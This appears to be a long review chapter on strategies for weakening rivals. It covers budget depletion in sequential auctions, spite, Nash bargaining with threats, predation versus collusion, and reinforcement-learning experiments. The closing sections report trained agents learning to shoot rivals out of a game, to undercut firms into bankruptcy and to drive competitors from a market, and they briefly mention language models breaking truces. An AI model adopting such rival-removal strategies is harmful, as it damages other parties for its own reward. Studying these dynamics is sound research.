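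Depleting a rival's budget is also profitable under milder assumptions. In one of Benoît and Krishna's examples, two items are worth 50 and 40 to every bidder, and the three bidders have budgets of 100, 80 and 20. The richest bidder could buy both items at full value but would gain nothing. It does better to bid the first item up to just below 50 and let the bidder with 80 win it. That rival then has about 30 left, so the richest bidder can buy the second item, worth 40, for about 30.

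### The risk of winning

The main risk for an agent that bids up prices to exhaust a rival's budget is that the rival stops bidding and the agent wins an item it doesn't want. How much this matters depends on the auction rules and on what the item is worth.

When the highest bidder pays its own bid, A risks little because it never bids above its limit of 4 in the example. When the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, the loser's bid sets the price, which gives the loser a reason to bid higher. Huang and colleagues analyze this version only roughly, but they suggest that the loser would bid up to the winner's limit. With budgets of 10 and 6, B would then pay 5 for the first item and A would pay 1 for the second.

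A would be bidding more than it wants to pay. If B bid 4.5 instead, A would get the first item for 4.5 and B would take the second for 5.5. A would finish with 5.5 rather than 9, and B with 0.5 rather than 1. B wouldn't do this if it cared only about its own result, but it could give up 0.5 to make A lose 3.5.

The risk is greater when the harmer has to bid more than the item is worth to it. Benoît and Krishna give an example of an ascending-price auction. Bidder 1 has a budget of 13 and values two items at 14 and 3. Bidder 2 has a budget of 11 and values them at 8 and 3. Bidder 2 pushes the price of the first item to 11, although it values the item at only 8. Bidder 1 pays 11 and has 2 left, so bidder 2 gets the second item for 2 and gains 1.

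Pushing the price only to 10 would achieve nothing, since bidder 1 would still have 3, the full value of the second item. Bidder 2 gains only as the price rises from 10 to 11. If bidder 1 drops out just before 11, bidder 2 loses almost 3 on the first item and can't afford to win the second. Since bidder 2 could gain 1 or lose about 3, it should push the price to 11 only if it is at least 75% sure that bidder 1 will stay in.

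In the example, bidder 2 knows bidder 1's values and budget, so it can be sure that bidder 1 prefers to win at any price below 11. A bidder that has to guess these numbers has much less reason to try to exhaust a rival's budget. The seller collects 13 in the example, compared with the 11 it would have collected from bidders with ample money, so it has no reason to discourage the tactic.

### Hidden budgets

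In the auction where A has 10 and B has 6, A can safely bid up to the gap between the budgets, 4, on the first item. If A knows only that B has between 5 and 8, the gap could be anything from 2 to 5. To avoid all risk, A has to assume that B has 8 and stop at 2. If B in fact has 6, A then saves 2 on the second item rather than 4, so B can halve the damage by keeping its balance private.

B's bids may not reveal its balance either. Benoît and Krishna point out that the poorer bidder often wins the first item, so a high bid is not a reliable sign of a large budget. This also makes the hidden-budget problem hard to solve, because the standard methods assume that a bidder with a larger budget bids more.

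Pitchik (2008), in *Budget-Constrained Sequential Auctions with Incomplete Information*, solves a version with two bidders who know only their own values and budgets. She assumes that neither can win both items, and that everyone learns the winner's budget after the first sale. The most a bidder should pay for the first item is then

(its value for the first item − its value for the second + the rival's budget) / 2.

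If the two items are worth the same to a bidder, this limit is half the rival's budget, which is why B's limit was 5. If the rival paid 5 of its 10 for the first item, it would have 5 left, and B would pay 5 for the second. A bidder therefore has to estimate its rival's budget even to decide the most it should pay for the first item.

Pitchik also finds that if the items are worth the same and richer bidders bid more, the later item sells for more on average. So the falling prices that Huang and colleagues prove may disappear when budgets are hidden. Laboratory evidence doesn't settle how much secrecy helps, because Pitchik and Schotter gave their bidders full information, as did Bergmann and Konovalov (2023) in a three-bidder version, *Auction design and order of sale with budget-constrained bidders*.

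A bidder that can't hide its budget may do better to bring a smaller one. Benoît and Krishna let two bidders choose their budgets before an auction of items worth 10 and 6. If both bring 16 or more, they bid the prices up to full value and neither gains. In one equilibrium they bring 11 and 5. The bidder with 5 spends all of it on the first item and gains 5, and its rival gets the second item free and gains 6. Buying both items at 5 each would also have gained the rival 6, so it has no reason to outbid the other bidder for the first item.

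The small budget protects its owner because the rival knows about it and is content with the second item. Benoît and Krishna add that the result doesn't depend on a binding promise, since neither bidder would find it worthwhile to phone for more money, even at a small cost.

### A third bidder

A third bidder limits how much a bidder can gain by depleting a rival's budget. In the opening example, A wants only the second item. If we add C, who has 3 and wants either item, C will bid 3 for the second item however much B has left, so A gains nothing from reducing B's budget below 3. Benoît and Krishna's general rule is that a bidder has no incentive to deplete a rival's budget below the third bidder's.

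In this case A doesn't need to bid on the first item. C wants it and will bid up to 3, so B has to pay 3 to win it and has 3 left. A then buys the second item for 3 instead of 6. C has depleted B's budget without meaning to, and A benefits without any risk of winning the first item.

Exhausting a rival's budget can also benefit several bidders at once. Suppose A and D have 10 each and want one item each, while B has 6 and wants everything. Three items are sold in turn, and only B has a use for the first. B's remaining budget will set the price of the other two. If A bids the first item up to 4, B has 2 left, so A and D each pay 2 later instead of 6. Both save 4, but only A risked buying an item it had no use for.

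A and D would therefore each prefer the other to do the pushing, and possibly neither will. This suggests that depletion is most likely when a single bidder would get most of the gain. That is an inference from small examples, since nobody in this line of work has solved the general case. Huang and colleagues write that it is unclear how their result about the order of wins would carry over even to three bidders.

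### Spite as the rival explanation

A bidder who simply dislikes seeing a rival do well will also push up prices. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) adds a spite parameter, α, to the standard model of a single auction. The winner's payoff is still the item's value to it minus the price, but a loser's payoff is −α times the winner's gain. A bidder with α = 0 is indifferent to its rivals' gains, and one with α = 1 dislikes a rival's gain as much as it values its own.

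When the winner pays the second-highest bid, an ordinary bidder bids exactly its value. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, bidders with α = 1 instead bid two thirds of their value plus one third in equilibrium, so one who values the item at 0.4 bids 0.6. Bidders with low values overbid the most because they are the most likely to lose and so to set the price that someone else pays.

When two bidders compete and the highest bidder pays its own bid, spiteful bidders bid two thirds of their value instead of half. Bids in one set of laboratory auctions match this prediction very closely. But Morgan and colleagues prove that a bidder who dislikes risk would make the same bids, so these auctions can't show whether spite or dislike of risk explains the results.

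Auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid provide better evidence, because people overbid there too and dislike of risk can't explain it. They might persist because they get poor feedback, since overbidding costs them money only when the highest rival bid falls between their value and their own bid. These experiments sold single items, so bidders had no later round to gain from. Some overbidding must therefore have a cause other than a wish to deplete a rival's budget.

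Morgan and colleagues leave open whether the motive is envy or "a shrewd calculation", and budget depletion fits their formula well. In the 10-and-6 auction, each extra unit B pays for the first item saves A one unit, so A behaves as if α were 1. In the three-item auction with budgets of 10 and 4, each extra unit B pays saves A two units, so α is 2. When only one item remains, a strategic bidder's α is 0.

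An experimenter could tell strategy from spite by observing when a bidder stops pushing up prices. A strategic bidder stops at the last item, when the experimenter refills every budget between sales, or once a third bidder's budget sets the later price, as C's budget of 3 does. A spiteful bidder has no reason to stop in any of these cases, because the extra payment still hurts B. People may have both motives, so overbidding in a single auction or on the last item gives a rough measure of how much to attribute to spite, risk or error before attributing the rest to strategy.

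Morgan and colleagues also propose having people bid against computers programmed to bid like humans. They designed this test to separate spite from dislike of risk, but it would also help separate spite from strategy. People should feel less spite towards a computer, and so bid less aggressively against it. A strategic bidder would push up a computer's price as hard as a person's, provided that the computer's budget carried over to the next sale.

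Their prediction for ascending auctions is less useful for this purpose. They expect bidders to drop out at their true values until two remain, and only those two to bid above their values. A strategic bidder would behave similarly, because dropping out while two others are still bidding doesn't change what the winner pays.

Outside the laboratory, a bidder's preparations may be better evidence of its motives than its bids are. Benoît and Krishna cite David Salant's account of how the US telephone company GTE prepared for the government's auctions of radio spectrum. Assessing rivals' budgets was a main part of the work, and Salant describes the advantage of bidding on less important licences to "make rivals spend more on some markets". A spiteful bidder might also study budgets, to see how far it could raise prices without winning, but it would have no reason to care what its rivals had left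 for the licences it wanted.

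## Bargaining theory: weakened rivals and the loss of cooperation

Negotiators, like bidders, can gain from weakening each other, because a party that would do badly without a deal has to settle for less. A party's disagreement point is what it gets if bargaining fails. A negotiator can therefore try to lower the other side's disagreement point to get better terms in later rounds.

### Dividing a surplus

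Economists usually start from the solution in Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which applies to two parties who can share a surplus if they agree. Nash set out conditions that a reasonable division should meet, such as that no other deal is better for both parties, that parties in identical positions gain equally, and that ruling out deals they would not have chosen does not change the division. He proved that only one division meets all the conditions, the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement points.

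When the parties are dividing money, the product is largest when they gain equally. With a surplus of *S* and disagreement points *d*₁ and *d*₂, party 1 therefore gets

*d*₁ + (*S* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 = *S*/2 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

If the surplus is 100 and both disagreement points are 20, each party gets 50. If party 1 cuts party 2's disagreement point to 0, party 1 gets 60 and party 2 gets 40. Party 1 gains 10 in every later round while the damage lasts. If the damage is permanent and the discount factor is 0.9, those gains are worth 90 today, so party 1 could spend almost that much on the harm and still profit. With a discount factor of 0.5, they are worth only 10.

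Southern Bell Telephone may have profited in this way in Richmond, Virginia. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2016) cites historians who found that it bought its competitor there in 1903 for a third of the original asking price. But Southern Bell had first endured five years of heavy losses, and the discount may not have made up for them.

A rival's alternatives don't always affect the split this much. Ray and Vohra (2024) study bargaining in which groups of players could leave and make their own deals. In their solution, such an alternative sets a minimum for the group's share, but the parties don't subtract it before sharing the gains. Suppose the same holds for a single rival with an outside offer of 20. The rival would get 50 anyway, so destroying the offer achieves nothing. If the offer were 70, the rival would get at least 70, and destroying the offer would cut its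 share to 50. Income a rival receives during the talks usually counts towards the split, whereas an offer it must leave the talks to accept is more like a minimum.

### Threats

Nash's 1950 model leaves out harm because it covers only cases where neither party can affect the other without its consent. He dropped that restriction in 1953. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) explains the version in which the players can pay each other. Each player declares a threat that it will carry out if the talks fail, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point. The players then choose the actions with the largest total payoff and divide it by the formula above. Only the difference between their payoffs at the disagreement point affects the shares, so each player picks the threat that shifts this difference most in its favour.

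In one example, player 1 can let a project go ahead or stop it. If it goes ahead, player 2 chooses whether player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 5, or they get 2 and 4. If player 1 stops it, both get 0. Without bargaining, player 1 would let it go ahead and they would get 1 and 5. By threatening to stop it, player 1 can reduce the difference between their payoffs to zero, so the project goes ahead and player 2 pays player 1 enough to leave each with 3.

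Kohlberg and Neyman then change the example so that player 2 can make player 1 lose a unit for stopping the project. The threat is now weaker, and the players get 2.5 and 3.5. Harm that lowers both sides' disagreement points equally doesn't change the split. In the example with a surplus of 100, cutting the rival's disagreement point by 20 gains a player 7.5 a round if it permanently lowers the player's own by 5, and nothing if it lowers it by 20.

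These results don't depend on the details of Nash's procedure. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, found that all the major solutions of this kind coincide when two players have full information and can transfer money. Kohlberg and Neyman (2015), in *The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games*, proved that the solution also exists and is unique when the players' actions change the state of the game. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) gives a similar uniqueness proof and applies the idea to learning agents.

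In this theory the parties always settle, so nobody carries out a threat. But player 2 has to believe that player 1 would give up its payoff of 1 to stop the project. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, show that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games where the players can sign contracts. A party that can't sign contracts has a reason to do the harm in advance, because this weakens the rival whether or not it would have believed a threat.

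### Bargaining over bargaining power

Parties sometimes bargain over the source of their own bargaining power. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that repeatedly divide a territory. In each round, state 1 proposes a division, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. War is costly and permanently eliminates the loser. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round, so each agreement sets the disagreement point for the next.

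Suppose each state holds half the territory and its chance of winning a war equals its share. Holding all the territory is worth 1 a round, a war would cost state 2 a total of 1, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. In Fearon's solution, state 1 takes an extra slice of *c*(1 − δ)² each round, where *c* is state 2's cost of war, so each slice is 1% of the territory. State 2 gives way every time because no single slice is worth a war, and after 50 rounds it has nothing left.

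If territory had no effect on military strength, state 1 would take 10% at once and then stop. When territory does affect strength, state 2 resists harder, so each slice is only a tenth as large, but state 1 keeps taking more.

The outcome depends on how strongly resources affect the odds of winning. If one extra percentage point of territory raises the chance of winning by more than one point, the state with the initial advantage eventually takes everything or nearly everything. If it raises the chance by half a point, the states settle at a stable division. With the numbers above, that division is 70 to 30 in state 1's favour. Fearon proves that similar patterns hold under any bargaining procedure in which both states can fight in any round, as long as the territory always shifts in the same direction.

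War wastes resources, so there should be a division that both states prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* examines why rational states may still fail to agree on one. In Fearon's 1996 model, states always agree if territory is divisible and small concessions have small effects on their chances of winning a war. They may fight if the next concession would sharply reduce one state's chances, for instance by letting the other state cross a river. The other state would like to promise not to exploit the crossing, but once across it would have an incentive to break that promise.

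Fearon suggests that the same problem could arise between firms that negotiate over market shares under the threat of a price war, if a larger share helps a firm win the war. His proofs concern the two states, and he offers the firms only as an analogy.

### Repetition and removal

Parties to a deal must agree on its terms and then keep to them. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models cooperation as a bargain followed by a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a party does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Fearon finds that when the parties care more about the future, a deal is easier to enforce, but they bargain harder over its terms because they will have to live with them for longer.

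Suppose two firms each earn 3 per round if they keep to an agreed price and 1 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Each firm cooperates until the other cheats, then cheats forever. Both firms value earnings in the next round at a fraction δ of the same earnings now. Cooperating is worth 3/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more.

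Dal Bó tested this theory in the laboratory in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*. Participants played prisoner's dilemmas, some with a fixed number of rounds and others in which chance decided after each round whether the game continued. The prospect of future rounds made them cheat significantly less, and the size of the effect was close to what the theory predicts.

Now add a move that removes the rival for good. A firm that uses it pays a one-time cost *c* and earns nothing else that round, but earns 5 in every round afterwards. Removal is worth −*c* + 5δ/(1 − δ), which is more than the value of cooperating when

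δ > (3 + *c*)/(5 + *c*).

The threshold is 0.67 when *c* is 1 and 0.8 when *c* is 5.

| Discount factor | Cooperate | Cheat, then both cheat | Remove the rival, *c* = 1 | Remove the rival, *c* = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.7 | 2.3 | −1.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 44 | 40 |

The firm with a discount factor of 0.4 cheats, the one with 0.6 does best by cooperating, and the one with 0.9 removes its rival. Caring about the future makes a firm cooperate only because its rival can retaliate later, and removing the rival ends that threat.

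These thresholds are too favourable to cooperation, because a firm could cheat first and remove its rival a round later. With a discount factor of 0.6 and a cost of 1, this is worth 8.9, compared with 7.5 for cooperating. At that cost, it beats cooperation at every discount factor if the rival only cheats back. The agreement therefore lasts only if each firm is willing to respond to cheating by trying to remove the cheater. If both firms then try at once and chance decides which survives, the cheater can expect only 6.65, so it does better to cooperate.

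In reinforcement learning, developers often set the discount factor close to 1. At 0.99, removal would yield a higher payoff than cooperation in this example at any cost below 195. Only experiments can show whether a trained agent would discover the move.

### What patience does

Under folk theorems, sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone. Vieille, Hörner and colleagues extend this result to some games with a changing state in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*. They assume that, for very patient players, the possible outcomes don't depend on the starting state. Wiseman points out that bankruptcy violates this assumption, because a bankrupt firm never comes back.

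He then proves the opposite result for firms that can drive one another out. Each firm's financial strength rises and falls over time, and any firm can start a price war that lasts until it or all its rivals are bankrupt. Suppose there are two firms, and a strong firm wins a price war against a weak one 60% of the time. If they cooperate, each will eventually be the strong one. A very patient firm loses little by waiting until then to start a price war, so each can count on about 60% of the monopoly profit. These shares add up to 120%, so the firms can't keep cooperating.

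The weak firm might offer the strong one a larger share to prevent the war. But the strong firm knows that the weak one would stop giving it that share once their positions reversed, so it attacks now, while it is at its strongest.

Wiseman proves that when firms are patient enough, every equilibrium leads quickly to a price war that leaves at most one survivor. He assumes that cooperating firms can avoid bankruptcy, that price wars can cause it, that financial strength keeps changing, and that no new firm can enter. He also assumes that a firm in the best possible position expects more from a price war than from an equal share of the joint profit. He extends the argument to a broad class of games in which a player can end the interaction. He expects the result to hold when firms can't see one another's strength, but he doesn't prove it.

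When firms are moderately patient, collusion may or may not survive the weakening of rivals. Wiseman's (2017) *Supplement to "When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?"* gives an example with three firms. In each round, a strong firm becomes weak with probability 0.15, and a weak firm in a price war goes bankrupt with probability 0.1. At a discount factor of 0.9, a strong firm facing two weak rivals can expect 33.28% of the monopoly profit if it undercuts them and starts a war. This is slightly less than the third it gets by colluding, so the cartel holds. At 0.95 it can expect 39.5%, and the cartel collapses.

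In another example, with four firms, collusion fails at a discount factor of 0.8 but holds at 0.82, because greater patience makes the one-off gain from undercutting less tempting. These are exact solutions for numbers Wiseman chose, so they show that patience can have either effect, but not how often each occurs in practice.

Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, model conflict over time and find that conflict wastes more when the parties care more about the future and when conflict is more effective. Coloma, in *An Integrated Model of Predation and Collusion*, finds that a patient firm preys on an impatient one. If both are patient, several outcomes are possible, including a long war of attrition.

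Laboratory evidence also offers some support. Tingley (2011) had participants bargain when one side was about to lose bargaining strength, and they were more likely to choose costly conflict when the interaction was more likely to continue. Dal Bó's participants cooperated more when continuation was more likely, but none of them could become permanently weaker.

### Counterparties and competitors

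In the removal example, the survivor earns 5 a round alone, compared with 3 while cooperating. Suppose instead that the rival is also a trading partner, and that the survivor earns only 2 a round without it. A cooperating firm then never gains from removing its rival, however patient it is, because it would pay *c* to earn 2 a round instead of 3. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost of 1, removal is worth 17 and cooperation 30. A firm might remove its partner only if cooperation has already broken down and each firm earns 1 a round, since it would earn 2 alone. With a cost of 1, removal is then worthwhile if the discount factor is above 0.67.

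A firm should therefore distinguish a counterparty, whose cooperation it needs for a deal, from a competitor for that counterparty's business. Suppose a supplier and a retailer bargain over a surplus of 100 each round, and each has a disagreement point of 20. The retailer's comes from the option of buying from a second supplier. If the first supplier drives the second out of business, the retailer's disagreement point falls to 0 and the first supplier's share rises from 50 to 60. If the first supplier instead ruins the retailer, it gets only its own disagreement payoff of 20.

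The supplier could weaken the retailer without ruining it, perhaps by delaying deliveries until the retailer runs short of cash. But a poorer retailer may also sell less. If the retailer's disagreement point falls to 0 and the surplus falls to *S*, the supplier gets 10 + *S*/2, which is more than 50 only if *S* stays above 80. The supplier therefore loses if the harm shrinks the surplus by more than a fifth.

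Some competitors aren't worth removing either. Wiseman gives the example of two firms at opposite ends of a line of customers, who each prefer the nearer firm. If the firms cooperate, each sells to its own half at the monopoly price. A sole survivor would still sell only to its own half, so it would gain nothing from its rival's exit. In an intermediate case, two firms can jointly earn 50% more than a lone survivor, so each gets 75% of the monopoly profit by cooperating. A firm would then start a price war only if it were more than 75% sure of winning.

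### Fear of being removed first

A firm may remove a rival it would rather cooperate with if it thinks the rival might remove it first. With a discount factor of 0.75 and a removal cost of 5, cooperating is worth 12 and removing the rival is worth 10, so neither firm wants to remove the other. But if one firm believes that, starting next round, there is a 7% chance each round that its rival will remove it, cooperating is worth only 9.9 to that firm, and it does better to remove the rival now.

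If the rival suspects that the firm is nervous, it has more reason to attack, which makes the firm's fear more reasonable. Cooperation can break down this way even though both firms would be better off cooperating and neither is acting out of spite.

Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism causes preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks by a side that gains from striking first, and wars over anything that affects future bargaining power. Wiseman adds that the prospect of a large shift in the parties' strength can be enough to start a war now, even if the shift would be gradual.

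### Third parties

If a firm removes a rival, a third firm could punish it but may also benefit from the rival's exit. In Kohlberg and Neyman's solution for three players, each player has a strength, defined as the largest difference it can guarantee between its own payoff and the combined payoff of the other two. If A lowers B's strength by 6 and nothing else changes, B loses 2, and A and C gain 1 each. C gains as much as A without spending anything to harm B, so it has little reason to object.

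C should worry about what happens next, however. In Wiseman's three-firm example, the cartel holds at a discount factor of 0.9, but two firms could not keep up the same collusion. If B disappears and A and C fight until one is bankrupt, C's expected share of the monopoly profit, calculated from Wiseman's figures, depends on how strong they are:

- 41% if C is strong and A is weak
- 30% if both are weak
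- 19% if both are strong
- 12% if C is weak and A is strong

Under the three-firm cartel, C gets 33%, so it gains from B's exit only if it is stronger than A when B exits. Otherwise C would benefit from helping to protect B, if it can foresee this and act in time. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) analyses war among any number of countries whose strength changes in this way.

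The threat of new competitors can also make firms value one another's survival, because an outsider might risk a price war against one firm but not against several at once. Wiseman proves that if new firms can enter at a cost, patient firms can sustain a cartel that jointly fights anyone who enters. The firms in the cartel cooperate, but their customers pay the monopoly price from the start.

### Restoring cooperation

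In Wiseman's model, the war starts because a weak firm can't credibly promise to keep giving a strong firm a large share after recovering. If firms could commit to future prices, the weak firm could make that promise and they could avoid the war. The strong firm would still get more than half, because it wouldn't accept less than it could win in a war.

Firms can sometimes cooperate without a binding commitment if the stronger firm gets a larger share of the profit. In another of Wiseman's examples, with a discount factor of 0.95, an equal split fails because a strong firm facing a weak one can expect 51.3% of the monopoly profit from a price war. If the stronger firm instead gets 90% of the profit whenever the two are unequal, its long-run share is 63.8% from cooperating and 57.7% from undercutting its rival and starting a war. The weak firm can expect 36.2% from cooperating, because it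 will sometimes be the strong one, and only 26.8% if it breaks the deal.

Insurance instead brings the removed rival back. Suppose that removal costs 1, the survivor earns 5 a round alone, and an insurer restores the rival after two rounds. A firm that removes the rival each time it returns pays 1 in one round and earns 5 in each of the next two, an average of 3 a round. Cooperating would earn the same average with no upfront cost. If the insurer took three rounds, the average would rise to 3.5, and a patient firm would do better by repeatedly removing its rival than by cooperating. An insurer therefore has to act within a round or two. Insurance also gives firms less reason to be careful with their money, because they know they will be restored.

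A price war couldn't drive American railways out of the market in the 1880s, because courts relieved bankrupt railways of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to win business. Wiseman cites their cartel as a case where his result doesn't apply and the usual arguments for cooperation among patient firms do.

Firms that can't always cooperate may still cooperate some of the time. In the last of Wiseman's examples, two firms charge the monopoly price while they are equally strong and fight a price war whenever one is stronger. A price war lasts 9.3 rounds on average. It ends in bankruptcy 56% of the time, and otherwise the firms become equal again and return to collusion. If both start weak, one goes bankrupt after 106 rounds on average, compared with 8.6 rounds if they fought from the beginning. A broken truce, like those between language models running simulated businesses,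 is therefore weak evidence that either side has changed its aims.

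## Experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning

The players in the models so far already know the best strategy, but a learning agent has to find it by trial and reward, and it may fail. If researchers reward the agent only for its own profit, they can also rule out spite as its motive for harming a rival, because nothing in its training makes the rival's loss valuable in itself.

### Knocking out a rival to get the apples

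*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment without prices or budgets. Two learning agents collect apples in a grid world called Gathering. Each apple earns 1 point and grows back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and if it hits the other agent twice, that agent disappears for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses points for a hit, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

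Over 40 million steps of training, each agent learned separately and treated the other as part of its environment. The agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. The result on removal time resembles the test of refilling a rival's budget, because the agents did less harm when the effect wore off sooner. This is good evidence of strategic harm, although the researchers counted shots rather than successful removals.

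Agents with a higher discount factor also fired more. Aiming takes time away from picking apples, and its benefit comes later. An apple 25 steps away is worth 0.78 of an apple now at the experiment's usual discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.07 at 0.9. In the bargaining examples, too, the patient firm removed its rival. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even patient agents left each other alone.

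Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of aiming, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In their other game, Wolfpack, two agents earn more by hunting together, and agents with larger networks cooperated more. Greater capacity seems to have helped agents learn whichever strategy was harder, so the result gives no general reason to expect more capable agents to be more aggressive.

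The researchers then matched agents trained in harsh conditions against agents trained in plentiful ones. Where the payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got that time. An agent could therefore learn to shoot either out of greed or to avoid being the only victim, and the number of shots doesn't show which.

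In HarvestPatch, a later game used in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), a single hit removes a player for 50 steps. Removal leaves fewer players competing for the apples, so it can also benefit players who never fired. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) reuses Gathering with policies that language models write, and also uses Cleanup, a game in which a penalty beam takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. The shooter's sacrifice appears directly in the Cleanup score, but in Gathering experimenters have to estimate it from lost picking time.

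### Undercutting rivals in a simulated economy

*Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues, 2024) studies learning agents that set prices in a simulated economy with 1,000 workers, a bank, 20 makers of machinery and 100 firms selling consumer goods. The consumer-goods firms normally follow a simple rule that moves their prices towards the market average. The researchers replaced between 1 and 20 of them with learning agents and rewarded each agent with its profit, or with −100 if it went bankrupt.

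When one learning agent competed with rule-following firms, its strategy depended on how many sellers each consumer compared. If consumers compared two, the learner sold a little at very high prices. If they compared five, it priced just below its competitors and sold much more than they did. Brusatin and colleagues call this second strategy dumping, and find that it made the rule-following firms more likely to go bankrupt and the economy less stable, although total output rose.

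The undercutting may be ordinary competition. The learner earned more than its rivals while it undercut them, so it made no visible sacrifice, and the bankrupt firms slowly recovered. It observed only its own price relative to the average and how far its output exceeded demand, so it could not single out a rival that was short of money. With a hundred sellers, it would also have gained little from one bankruptcy.

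Dumping was no longer profitable when three or more learners shared one policy, and they all priced close to the market. Learners with separate policies did better. Three such learners kept dumping, and larger numbers split into groups with different strategies, which raised their total profit even though they could not communicate.

### A market that firms can be driven out of

*Algorithmic Predation* tests predation more directly. Its market comes from a 1965 model by Selten, in which customers move only gradually to cheaper firms. Each firm has a demand *D*, which is the price at which it would sell nothing. At a price *p* it sells *D* − *p* units, and with a unit cost of *c* it earns (*p* − *c*)(*D* − *p*). Its demand in the next round is

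*D* + average price − *p*.

A firm that charges less than the average gains customers for later rounds. Selten solved this model for firms that always stay in the market. The 2025 study adds a rule that a firm leaves the market permanently when its demand falls below its unit cost, because no customer would then pay enough to cover that cost.

The departed firm's customers pass to the survivors. The study measures the number of customers by the area under a firm's demand line, which is proportional to *D*², and keeps the total unchanged when a firm leaves. If the departed firm had demand *G*, a survivor's new demand is

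√(*D*² + *w* × *G*²),

where *w* is its share of the survivors' combined demand.

For example, suppose three firms start with a demand of 1 and hold the prices below for two rounds. The average price is 0.74.

| Firm | Unit cost | Price | Demand in round 2 | Demand after round 2 | Demand after the exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 1.36 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
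| 2 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 | none |

Firm 2's demand falls below 0.80, so it leaves, and the other two firms divide its customers.

Nobody has solved the model with exits by hand, so the researchers trained firms to play it. Each firm's neural network takes in what the firm can observe and gives a probability for each price. In each step of self-play training, the three networks play 20,000 games against one another, and the algorithm shifts each network towards the prices that earned its firm more. After 1,000 steps, or 20 million games, the researchers fix each firm's strategy at its most likely prices.

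Every game had three firms and four rounds. Firms 1 and 2 always had a unit cost of 0.8, while firm 0's cost took 60 values from 0.42 to 0.95. At each cost, the researchers tried two learning algorithms, PPO and Reinforce, and two information settings. The firms saw everyone's demand in one setting and only the round number in the other. Repeating each combination with five random seeds gave 1,200 training runs.

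### How close the firms came to equilibrium

Learning agents often fail to reach an equilibrium, so the researchers checked each result with a method from *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler, 2023). The method holds the other firms' strategies fixed and searches a grid of alternative strategies for the one that would earn a firm the most. No firm in any run could have gained more than 0.032 by changing its strategy alone.

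Whether that is small depends on the firm. A firm with a demand of 1 and a cost of 0.8 can earn at most 0.01 in a round, by selling 0.1 units at 0.9. Firm 0 could earn much more when its cost was low. In the runs where firm 0's cost was below 0.685, its possible gain never exceeded 5% of the best payoff it could have reached. In those runs, firms 1 and 2 could gain at most 0.010, but their possible gain reached almost 50% of their best payoff. The paper attributes the high ratios to payoffs close to zero.

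The check is therefore stronger evidence that the predator played well than that its victims did. If the victims defended themselves badly, the results would make predation look easier than it is.

The method also checks for a Nash equilibrium, not a subgame-perfect one, so it would accept an empty threat like the one in the chain-store game. This matters less here because the predator does cut its prices before the rival leaves.

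### What the firms learned

The outcome depended on how firm 0's cost compared with the other two firms' 0.8. The study identifies four regimes:

- **Dominance.** Firm 0 has a very large cost advantage and drives out both rivals.
- **Predation.** Its advantage is smaller, and it drives out one rival and shares the market with the other.
- **Competition.** Costs are similar enough that all three firms stay.
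- **Marginalisation.** Firm 0 has a large disadvantage, and the other two drive it out.

A cost of 0.51 puts firm 0 in the predation regime. In the learned strategy, it opens with prices close to its cost and pushes firm 2 out by the third round, after which firms 0 and 1 both raise their prices. In the equilibrium of the same market without exits, firm 0 raises its price gradually, while firms 1 and 2 charge identical prices that fall slightly over time.

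This happened even when firms could see only the round number. Each firm's strategy was then a list of four prices, and firm 0 could not have checked whether its rival was weakening. The regimes and the effects on welfare were very similar in both information settings. An agent can therefore drive out a rival without observing it, provided its training has already fitted its prices to the rival's costs. These agents had 20 million practice games against the same two rivals, which a firm in a real market would not have.

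### Measuring the incentive to prey

Low early prices don't prove predation in this market, since firms also cut prices to win customers for later rounds. The study therefore compares each firm's profit with what it would earn in the equilibrium without exits. Call the firm's actual profit in a round *r* and the benchmark profit *b*. The predatory incentive is

−(sum of max(0, *b* − *r*) before the exit) + (sum of max(0, *r* − *b*) from the exit onwards).

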